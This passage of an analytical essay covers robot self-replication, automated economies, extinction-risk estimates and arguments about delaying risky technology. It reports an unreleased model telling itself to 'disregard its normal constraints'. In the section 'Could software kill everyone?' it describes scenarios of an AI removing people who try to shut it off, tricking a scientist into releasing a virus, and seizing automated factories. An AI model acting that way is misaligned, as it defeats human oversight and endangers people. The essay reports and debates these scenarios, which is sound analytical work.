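Not all prices would rise, either. Binder expects manufactured goods to become more expensive at first, as investors compete for machinery, and then much cheaper. But robots cannot manufacture more land or sunlight, and people need both to grow food. This makes Moravec's argument strongest for a very large robot economy. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,000 per person, if each used 100 watts like a human body. Getting the same 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear fuel instead would warm the Earth by about 4°C in Freitas's model.

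### Living on taxes

Moravec wanted governments to tax robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He also described a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries.

Giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would probably be affordable. Binder estimates that it would take more than ten times today's physical output. After ten doublings, the economy would produce 1,024 times as much as today, so a tax of a little over one per cent of output would cover this.

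Making sure that somebody kept paying people would be harder. Moravec and Binder both compare an automated country to an oil state, but draw opposite conclusions. Moravec admired Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do and citizens enjoy free health care and undemanding jobs. Binder observes that rulers who live on oil money can ignore their people, and often do. He argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end both needs. Even the oil states that treat their citizens well support Binder's point, because the citizens' comfort depends on what their rulers choose to give them.

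Moravec relied on voters to protect their pensions. In his plan, robots would not vote, and people would build human rights and antitrust law into the software of the robot companies, which would then be "happy to die to ensure their legality". He expected an occasional rogue company and wanted the law-abiding ones to suppress it, by force if necessary. Developers cannot yet reliably build such constraints into software. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to a CNN report that Scripps News carried.

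He also expected companies to leave places that taxed them too heavily. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he suggested to Blair that international rules could protect countries too weak to make companies pay. Such rules would have to last as long as people depended on the tax money.

### Successors, merger and extinction

Moravec did not expect people to keep their place for ever, and this did not greatly trouble him. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that robots could "displace us from existence", but he regarded them as humanity's children and thought people should eventually "bow out", though they could arrange a comfortable retirement first. The Futurist (1999) reported that he compared retired people to animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

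Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines and become nearly immortal. The computer designer Danny Hillis was willing to exchange his body for a silicon one if he could live to 200. Joy thought that robots that replaced people "would in no sense be our children" and that people who downloaded themselves into machines would probably stop being human.

These writers share much of the forecast but disagree about what has to survive. If humanity is a biological species, it goes extinct when the last human body dies, even if everyone chose to become a machine. Kurzweil believes that each person's mind is what matters, in which case a successful merger kills nobody. Moravec went further and was content for individual people to disappear as long as their successors carried on. *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) describes intelligent machines that "share our goals and values" as children of our minds.

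That description fits badly with Moravec's argument that robots would displace people. Robots that let people starve for lack of money do not share the values of most parents or children. His reassurance applies only if the robots that take over are kinder than the ones in his free market.

Kurzweil's reassurance depends on whether a person can survive the move into a machine. Moravec proposed that people who wanted to become robots should give up their legal status as humans, take a payment and leave the Earth. He thought voters might let each of them leave behind a copy, altered to prefer staying. But two people with the same memories can go on to live separate lives, which is a reason to doubt that copying a mind preserves the person. If a surgeon destroyed the original and kept the copy, the original might have died. Joy's view is harder to defend if artificial parts replace the body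 and brain one at a time, because there is no obvious moment at which the person dies.

The philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious. If he was right, a world of machines that talked and worked like people would contain no experience, and even Moravec might not want such heirs. Moravec thought that a robot able to model its own mind and other people's would have something very close to human consciousness. Nobody has a test that could settle this, so people might have to decide whether to merge with machines without knowing whether anyone conscious would be left afterwards.

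### How fast robots could multiply

Forecasters now mostly treat self-replication as something an industry does. Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, doubt that any single robot will copy itself. They think many kinds of machines in many factories would together make more of every kind.

They expect AI to start by directing human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could advise them on every movement. Better workers, better-run companies and office workers moving into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, and the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. In the last stage, the machines would shrink to the molecular scale. This stage assumes that something like Drexler's assemblers can work.

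Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of a fully automated robot workforce in two ways:

- **From factories.** For every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, American manufacturers added $2.60 of value in 2022. A factory that made only more factories would therefore need about two years to reproduce its own value. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.
- **From wages.** A robot that works day and night as well as an excellent labourer might do the work of six people earning $40,000 each, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the time and expense of building new factories raises this to between one and two years, and removing human labour costs brings it back to about one.

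They call their work a rough research note, and at one point conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Binder also arrives at about a year. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and the owners reinvested everything. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Unlike an estimate based on a robot's payback time, his method includes the steel, electricity and machine tools that each industry needs. But both estimates assume that AI can replace every worker, so their agreement is not evidence that it can.

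Suppose manufacturers start with 100,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than Davidson and Hadshar think anyone had made by 2025. To reach 8 billion, or about one per person, the number must double 16.3 times. At one doubling a year, that takes about 16 years.

Manufacturers usually get better with practice, though. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first doubling takes T years, and the doubling time halves after every k doublings, the total time can never exceed

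kT(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2kT

With T = 1 and k = 3, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The robots reach 8 billion in just under six years. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

| Doubling time halves after | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| never | 16 years | 49 years |
| every 5 doublings | 9 years | 27 years |
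| every 3 doublings | 6 years | 18 years |
| every doubling | 2 years | 6 years |

The shorter times are hard to believe. In the six-year case, factories would have to build the last four billion robots in about 11 days. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, so they also use animals to gauge what is physically possible. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

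### What could slow them down

Human labour would limit growth until robots could do all the work. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. People would then be the factories' "vitamin" part, one the factories need but cannot make. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, which is plausible if they simply haven't got to those tasks yet, but less so if those tasks are the hardest to automate.

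Mining looks like a weaker limit. It makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even much higher mining costs would hardly slow the rest of the economy. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at present costs. Electricity supply would also grow slowly at first, taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

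Chips are harder to judge. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect growth, because they are a small share of what the economy produces. But a missing part can stop a production line even if the part is cheap. His tables record the average spending of whole industries, so they cannot show whether one specialized machine for making advanced chips would delay all other production. Paying ten times as much for such a machine might not make it arrive any sooner.

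People might also decide against this kind of growth. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer, and a two-year lead would give it four times its rival's production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might be better placed to win such a race. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum added that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can't show whether governments would permit what factories could do.

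### What robot makers have shown

On 3 February 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on X that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, "will be the first Von Neumann machine", a self-replicating machine able to build a civilization by itself on any viable planet. Finviz and Teslarati both quote the post. In another post he called Optimus "the Von Neumann probe", from which Teslarati inferred that Optimus robots could make other Optimus robots. According to Basenor's *Elon Musk*, a post on a vendor's blog, he said in March that the robot would do this in combination with solar power.

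Musk's forecasts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, have a poor record. In April 2024 he expected it to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. By July he had postponed useful robots to 2025 and hoped for high production in 2026 (Morris, 2024). Fortune (2025) reported in September that production had hit many snags, while Musk predicted that Optimus would one day make up 80 per cent of Tesla's value.

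That autumn Musk told investors that an Optimus had performed kung fu at a film premiere with nobody controlling it. In December, Fortune (2025) still reported that it was unclear whether the robots relied on human assistance. Even without human control, the performance would be poor evidence that the robot could manufacture anything.

Optimus has more than 10,000 unique parts, and nobody had mass-produced any of them before. According to Electrek, Musk said production would move only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest part", declined to give a target for 2026 and expected the first robots to have simple factory skills. CNN reported in September 2026 that Musk had not got the robots to start building one another.

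To reproduce themselves fully, robots would have to do more than assemble finished parts. As in NASA's plan for a lunar factory, they would also have to make the parts, including chips, motors and batteries, and the equipment that produces them. Today, making a humanoid robot from ore takes something close to an entire industrial economy, with people working in every part of it.

### Could software kill everyone?

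In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic because he thought its work was too dangerous. Journalists then asked how software could physically kill 8 billion people. CNN put the question to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who both take the danger seriously. It also interviewed the sceptics Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science.

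Soares worries about robots that can build power stations, factories and more robots, which he calls "a new mechanical life form". He argues that at some point the AI could get rid of people who tried to switch it off. Even if it did not hate people, an AI that wanted to run more computers and did not care about human survival might remake the world in a way people could not survive. This resembles the competition for matter, energy and space that Moravec describes, except that Moravec's competition takes place in a market.

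Larsen described how an AI might kill people without using robots. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more capable system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI might do this work itself in an automated laboratory.

Xing replied that a design is not a virus. He compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, and said the order of the pieces, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. He added that designs for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, yet few people have them because laws and police control the supplies. Khlaaf wanted claims that someone could prove or disprove. She pointed out that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive because the machines had no internet connection.

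Stuxnet supports both sides, because isolating the machines made the attack much harder but somebody still got the worm in. Larsen's scenario depends on that kind of human help. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, describes a RAND study in which researchers took engineered germs seriously but expected people, rather than an AI acting alone, to carry out such an attack.

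When asked for details, Soares argues that an AI that kept improving itself would find methods that humans can't imagine. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving", and he has a point, because it could fill any gap in any scenario. Coxon himself admitted that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

The robot scenario depends much less on unknown methods. Companies would build the automated factories openly because they would be profitable, and laws that keep chemicals from terrorists would not stop a licensed manufacturer with paying customers. Davidson and Hadshar think many of the ways an AI could overthrow humanity involve controlling new infrastructure like this. The scenario still requires an AI that can keep control of the factories and wants to use them against people, and the spread of robots would not show that either condition held.

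The factories' lack of closure offers some protection for now. An AI that killed everyone today would lose the people who run its power stations and replace its chips, so an AI trying to keep itself running would have a reason to wait. This would not protect against a reckless AI or someone using AI to make a germ. Khlaaf could also measure closure, because engineers could count the hours of human work that go into each robot, from the mine to the finished machine, and see how quickly the number falls. As that number approached zero, people would lose the ability to stop the machines by refusing to work.

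## Estimates of the chance of extinction

Joy cited two estimates of the danger, neither specific to nanotechnology. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil saw "a better than even chance of making it through". Leslie's figure covers all causes of extinction, including wars, diseases and asteroids, and in his 1996 book *The End of the World* he applies it to the next five centuries. A 30 per cent risk over that period is about 7 per cent per century if the risk is the same in every century. Kurzweil's remark includes no period or method, and he added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

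Leslie thought the risk was substantially higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter argued that we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion (extinction fairly soon) or 20 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of these people, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1/2 in the short history and 1/200 in the long one. Someone who started with a 10 per cent belief in the short history should then raise it to

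(0.1 × 1/2) ÷ (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/200) ≈ 92 per cent

The argument cannot produce an estimate of the risk by itself, since it only revises an existing one. It also assumes that you can treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, which many philosophers reject. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, rate such arguments very low for rigour. One version gives a chance below 2.5 per cent that humanity will not last another 5,100 years, while another gives a 20 per cent chance that it will not survive the next century. None of these arguments identifies a cause of extinction, so they cannot show that replicators are more dangerous than asteroids.

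Two later estimates also concern the future in general, not nanotechnology alone. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Beard and colleagues list this among estimates of human extinction, though a civilization can collapse and leave survivors, and they class it as an opinion without clear reasoning. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, at one in six over the next hundred years. Ord gave separate figures for several dangers, such as one in 30 for engineered pandemics, but he included nanotechnology in a single figure of one in 50 for all "other" dangers that people might create. His figures are judgements he made after studying the evidence, not the results of a formula.

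### Estimates for nanotechnology

The best-known estimates for nanotechnology itself come from an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The organizers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers but not how many people responded.

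| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

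Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, and more likely than anything else. They thought these weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to kill everyone, which fits Phoenix and Drexler's view that nobody will build a runaway replicator by mistake.

The extinction figure for weapons is hard to defend, however. It is half the figure for a billion deaths, which suggests that a nanotechnology attack on that scale would have about an even chance of killing everyone. This inference is rough, because the ratio of two medians need not be the typical respondent's ratio. For wars in general, the same comparison gives about one in eight. Even the war that Gubrud and Treder feared would probably leave survivors.

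The forecasting website Metaculus also asks, in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), whether a failure of nanotechnology will be to blame if a global catastrophe occurs by 2100. It defines a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Other questions cover how likely a catastrophe is, and whether it would go on to kill at least 95 per cent of people within 25 years. Metaculus gives a formula that multiplies the answers to estimate the chance of "near extinction".

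According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), forecasts in June 2022 implied a 0.17 per cent chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.06 per cent chance of near extinction. By September 2023, an update had reduced these to 0.02 and 0.01 per cent. No discovery about nanotechnology in those fifteen months seems to justify cutting the chance of catastrophe by a factor of eight.

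The numbers also depend on how the website combines its users' answers. The figures above give more weight to people with good forecasting records. In December 2024, the ordinary community forecast, from 175 people, was that nanotechnology would cause 3 per cent of catastrophes. Even if the chance of any catastrophe were only 10 per cent, a nanotechnology catastrophe would be 0.3 per cent likely, fifteen times the previous year's weighted figure.

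One Metaculus user joked that forecasters should always predict survival, because nobody will be around to deduct points if they are wrong. Another replied that points awarded in 2100 are worthless to people who will be dead by then. If so, the scoring gives those people little reason to predict accurately.

*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of nanotechnology causing extinction this century at 0.245 per cent, about a twentieth of the Oxford figure for weapons. Other estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, so the third digit is meaningless.

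Some of the disagreement is about which disasters to count. With eight billion people alive, a disaster that left 400 million survivors would count as near extinction on Metaculus but could well be "endurable" in Bostrom's terms.

### Forecasts that leave nanotechnology out

The largest recent forecasting exercise on human extinction did not estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, argued in teams about threats to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' figures into AI, nuclear weapons,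 engineered and natural germs, and causes that do not involve people. Nanobots appear only in a list of ways an AI might kill everyone.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that each of 16 kinds of calamity would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. The list includes an alien invasion (0.00014 per cent) and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in (0.13 per cent). Nanotechnology is not on it, or on the group's list of further topics it would have covered with more energy. A replicator outbreak would have to come under "the unexpected", which the forecasters gave a 21 per cent chance.

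In 2008, nanotechnology weapons shared first place among the causes of extinction, but by 2022 forecasters were leaving them off the list. Progress on molecular machines had been slow, while AI had advanced quickly. People who still worried about replicators increasingly expected an AI to design them, and a forecaster would probably count deaths from such replicators under AI. Nobody had shown that molecular machines were impossible or harmless.

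The omission is weak evidence that the danger is small. If many forecasters had expected free-range replicators within ten years, somebody would probably have added them to Samotsvety's list. The omission is much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because tournament organizers can ask only a limited number of questions and tend to choose threats that people are already discussing.

### Why the estimates are weak

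Forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that were deadly enough to qualify. That gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰, or about 34 per cent, of at least one in the next decade, which Samotsvety lowered to 22 per cent to account for changes such as better medicine. Forecasters have no such count for free-range self-replicating machines, because nobody has built one. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so their probability cannot be calculated from past events.

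Estimates can differ even when there is a good historical record. Samotsvety's methods for estimating the chance of another solar storm as large as the one in 1859 gave answers from 0.7 to more than 11 per cent per decade. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of an alien invasion, for which there is no record, differed by a factor of 400,000.

Many writers on extinction therefore rely on opinion. Beard and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the sources they reviewed did so at least partly. Opinion surveys can cancel out individual errors, but only if people judge independently and do not share a bias. The people surveyed at the Oxford conference had chosen to spend four days on global catastrophes, and the speakers included Treder and Phoenix on molecular manufacturing. People who dismissed the subject presumably did not attend. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with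 caution. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the published medians too high.

The wording of a question can affect estimates of extinction risk more than respondents' knowledge does. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. People answering in percentages may think of 1% as the smallest sensible answer.

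Discussion does not reliably settle these differences either. The tournament's experts and superforecasters had four months to debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The organizers could not directly reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. They may have been better forecasters in general, or may just have known their colleagues well.

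### Multiplying the steps

One way to improve on a bare guess is to divide a scenario into steps, estimate the chance of each if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. According to Hadshar, he gave his four steps chances of 65, 80, 40 and 65 per cent, which multiply to about 14 per cent.

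The same method works for a free-range replicator. These figures are purely illustrative:

1. Somebody becomes able to build one by 2100: 10 per cent.
2. If so, somebody releases one: 20 per cent.
3. If so, it defeats every defence and spreads worldwide: 50 per cent.
4. If so, nobody survives: 10 per cent.

The chance of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

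Someone who agrees with Bradbury that satellites and simple weapons would stop nearly all outbreaks might change the third step from 50 to 5 per cent, which lowers the answer to one in 10,000. Finney and Bradbury argued over that step for days while working from the same paper, so a tenfold disagreement is easy to imagine. Smalley would have put the first step at practically zero, which would make the answer practically zero whatever the other figures were. Errors also multiply, so if all four figures are three times too high, the answer is 81 times too high.

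Estimates have also differed widely for a danger that scientists know far better, the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of this risk. Both multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes control, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Combining the most extreme value for every step does not give the real range of uncertainty, because several independent estimates are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. But when one person supplies every number, the errors may not be independent, since someone who is optimistic about chemistry may also be optimistic about terrorists.

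The method has three other weaknesses. First, the steps affect one another. A world that can build replicators can probably build better defences too, so today's defences are a poor guide to the third step. Second, the calculation covers only one route to extinction, so an estimate of the total risk from nanotechnology has to include the others, such as weapons that do not copy themselves. Third, dividing a scenario too finely can make almost anything look unlikely. If it is split into ten steps and each is given a probability of at most 90 per cent, the answer will always be below 35 per cent.

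### Why people still use numbers

Beard and colleagues found serious faults in every method they examined but still want researchers to produce estimates. People have to decide which dangers to work on first, and whether to develop a technology that reduces one risk while increasing another. A government that pays for pandemic research but not for defences against replicators has already compared the two risks, even if it never wrote down a figure. A written estimate at least lets other people check it for mistakes.

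This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon estimates, but it does not make a particular estimate trustworthy. Beard and colleagues complain that researchers keep repeating poor figures when better ones exist. They recommend methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, read one another's reasons and then revise. For nanotechnology, publishing where experts disagree about each step would be more useful than another median for the whole scenario, because it would show which research could narrow the range.

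Estimating the chance of extinction was easier for the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, because the answer depended only on physics. Joy recounts that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and that Edward Teller, who had first raised the worry, later ruled it out entirely. With better chemistry, researchers could determine whether anyone can build a free-range replicator, but they could not calculate whether somebody would release it.

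## How technologists weigh the benefits against extinction

Whether to accept a risk of extinction depends on what people would gain as well as on how likely extinction is. Both sides think the gains could be enormous. Joy wrote that each of the three technologies he feared also offered "untold promise".

### What the technology is supposed to provide

Drexler's main promise was cheap goods. In *Engines of Creation*, he describes a rocket engine growing in a closed steel vat. Assemblers that have multiplied in another vat flow in, link into a scaffold in the shape of the engine, and build it from chemicals pumped past them. The job takes less than a day and almost no human labour, and the engine weighs less than a tenth as much as a metal one. He expected assemblers to make virtually anything this way, including solar collectors to supply energy, from common materials and in factories as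 clean as forests.

*Unbounding the Future*, a later book Drexler co-wrote, goes further. As Joy summarizes it, assemblers could make possible very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, essentially complete clean-up of the environment, spaceflight more accessible than crossing an ocean is today, and the return of extinct species.

The most ambitious promised benefits are medical. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe, Drexler (1985) said that cell repair machines could let people "live indefinitely in perfect health". Freitas has since written a technical series on medical nanorobots, and in 2007 he published a proposal for robots that would enter cells and replace their chromosomes. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expects biotechnology to overcome cancer and greatly lengthen human life even before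 people merge with machines.

Replicators could also help people settle space, starting with factories like the one NASA's team designed for the Moon. A bolder idea is a probe that travels to another star, copies itself from local material and sends the copies onward.

Most of these benefits do not require a machine that can forage and multiply in the wild.

| Promised benefit | What has to copy itself | Free-range replicators needed? |
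|---|---|---|
| Cheap goods and solar collectors | Assemblers or factories with supplied chemicals | No |
| Cell repair | At most, the factory that makes the robots | No |
| Cleaning up pollution | Possibly the cleaning machines | No, but they might be cheaper |
| Factories on the Moon | Most of the factory, with some parts from Earth | No, but they would save on shipping |
| Probes that settle other star systems | The whole probe, from local material | Yes |

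Freitas argues that the broad benefits of molecular manufacturing do not depend on machines copying themselves, even if the machines are able to. But *Engines of Creation* describes one benefit on Earth that seems to need something close to a free-range replicator. It suggests that foresters might plant assembler "seeds" that use soil, air and sunlight to grow into spaceships. People could give up this use without much hardship.

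Banning free-range replicators would therefore give up very little, at least on Earth, while banning all molecular manufacturing would give up every benefit in the table, if the technology works at all. But the narrower ban would leave the other dangers in place, because a factory that makes medical robots cheaply could make weapons just as cheaply.

Kurzweil thinks the benefits and dangers of technology are hard to separate, and quotes Kaczynski in support. Kaczynski argued that people can't keep modern medicine and give up the rest of modern technology, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy. This is a good argument against giving up whole fields, but it has little force against a ban on self-replicating machines that forage for raw materials, because medicine doesn't need them. Kurzweil himself supports such a ban.

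### What a year's delay would cost

The choice is harder for the technologies that provide most of the benefits. If a government delayed molecular manufacturing for a year to make it safer, people whom the technology would have saved that year would die.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose that molecular manufacturing would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. With about 8.3 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

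62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075

or about three-quarters of a percentage point. A reduction from 3 per cent to 2 per cent would justify the wait, for example, but a reduction from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent would not.

This example greatly overstates the technology's likely benefit, since even perfect medicine would not prevent every death from murder or a plane crash. If molecular manufacturing prevented only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths, and the threshold would fall to 0.075 percentage points. If the technology also gave each of those people only ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000.

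Other treatments lower the threshold too. If biologists cured half of all cancers without assemblers, those patients would no longer die because assemblers were delayed. Since 1986, molecular technology has advanced mainly through biology and wet chemistry, not through rigid machines like Drexler's. Kurzweil asks whether we should tell cancer patients that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments, but we could delay assemblers without cancelling any of them.

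Doubts about whether assemblers can work reduce both the expected benefit and the expected danger, so they do not lower the threshold in the same way. If Smalley was right, assemblers could not cure disease or consume living things. The threshold falls only when people doubt the benefits more than the danger. There is some reason to do so, because designing a machine that destroys cells takes far less knowledge of them than designing one that repairs them.

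### Four rules for one decision

Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and that the technology would end all deaths if it did not cause extinction. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether to wait.

Someone who maximizes expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If each present life counts equally and nothing else counts, the delay saves an expected 0.5 per cent of 8.3 billion people, or about 41 million, but loses 62 million, so this person would go ahead. If the technology would prevent only half of all deaths, the delay loses 31 million, and the same person would wait.

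A weaker version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It would allow the delay without clearly requiring it. A stronger version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. It would require the delay, because a 1 per cent chance of extinction is not safe, and would still forbid the technology a year later, when the chance had fallen to 0.5 per cent. The usual objection is that waiting can also do serious harm. Officials could not show that the delay was safe either, because 62 million people would die during it.

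Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative. It treats the freedom to innovate as valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. More says they should rely on evidence rather than popular fears, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and keep any restriction in proportion to the probable harm. His principle would probably favour going ahead here, unless there were strong evidence that delay would reduce the risk. It works well for dangers that people can observe on a small scale and then correct, but badly for extinction, because nobody can point to an earlier case and definitive evidence would arrive too late.

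Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks proposed maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This rule favours delaying a technology if the delay would cut existential risk by half a percentage point, which is a large reduction, unless waiting would increase other existential risks by as much. The technology's benefits don't affect this answer, whether it would end all deaths or only make chairs cheaper. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, since preventing such disasters is not the only thing that matters.

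But his rule does not support giving up the technology forever, because doing so could itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity needed molecular manufacturing to fulfil its potential.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) at first seems to treat these potential lives as a reason to settle space quickly. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

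His larger estimate depends directly on Drexler's technology. Bradbury had calculated that computers built with molecular nanotechnology could get 10⁴² operations a second from one star. Bostrom allows 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain, so all the stars together could run

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at once. Searle would presumably deny that these were people at all, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

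Bostrom then argues that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can delay a technology by decades at most. If a civilization would otherwise flourish for a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad, on average, as a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That threshold is more than seven million times lower than the one for present people.

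Replicating space probes are the clearest case of a benefit that needs free-range replication. On Bostrom's reasoning, though, delaying their launch by a thousand years would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million.

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction. Estimates of the risk from nanotechnology differ by factors of hundreds, and a delay might slightly increase the risk in a way nobody has considered. Bostrom gives good reasons to care about the size of the risk, but his argument cannot show whether a particular delay would increase or reduce it.

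More had made a related complaint in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might gain an infinite reward. More accused Joy of biasing the argument by assuming that relinquishment would work and that little would be lost. He was right that Joy barely considered what would be lost. But the comparison fits arguments about one chance in a billion much better, because Joy cited a risk of 30 per cent or more, which is serious even without infinite stakes.

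### Counting only people alive today

Many people think that someone who is never born has lost nothing. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each person then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease.

He added that some people alive today might live to benefit from settling space, perhaps because nanotechnology had reversed ageing. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. Someone who cares only about present people therefore has a strong reason to want the technology before those people die.

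His 2026 paper develops this reasoning for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The arithmetic applies equally to any other technology that might either end ageing or kill everyone. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect about 1,400 more years. Going ahead immediately, rather than never, therefore increases life expectancy if the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfies

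(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares going ahead now with never going ahead, so it can't show whether waiting would be better. When Bostrom allows for a delay, he usually finds that waiting a few years at most is best. Longer delays make sense if the initial risk is very high and researchers reduce it slowly but steadily. He prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the real system to test.

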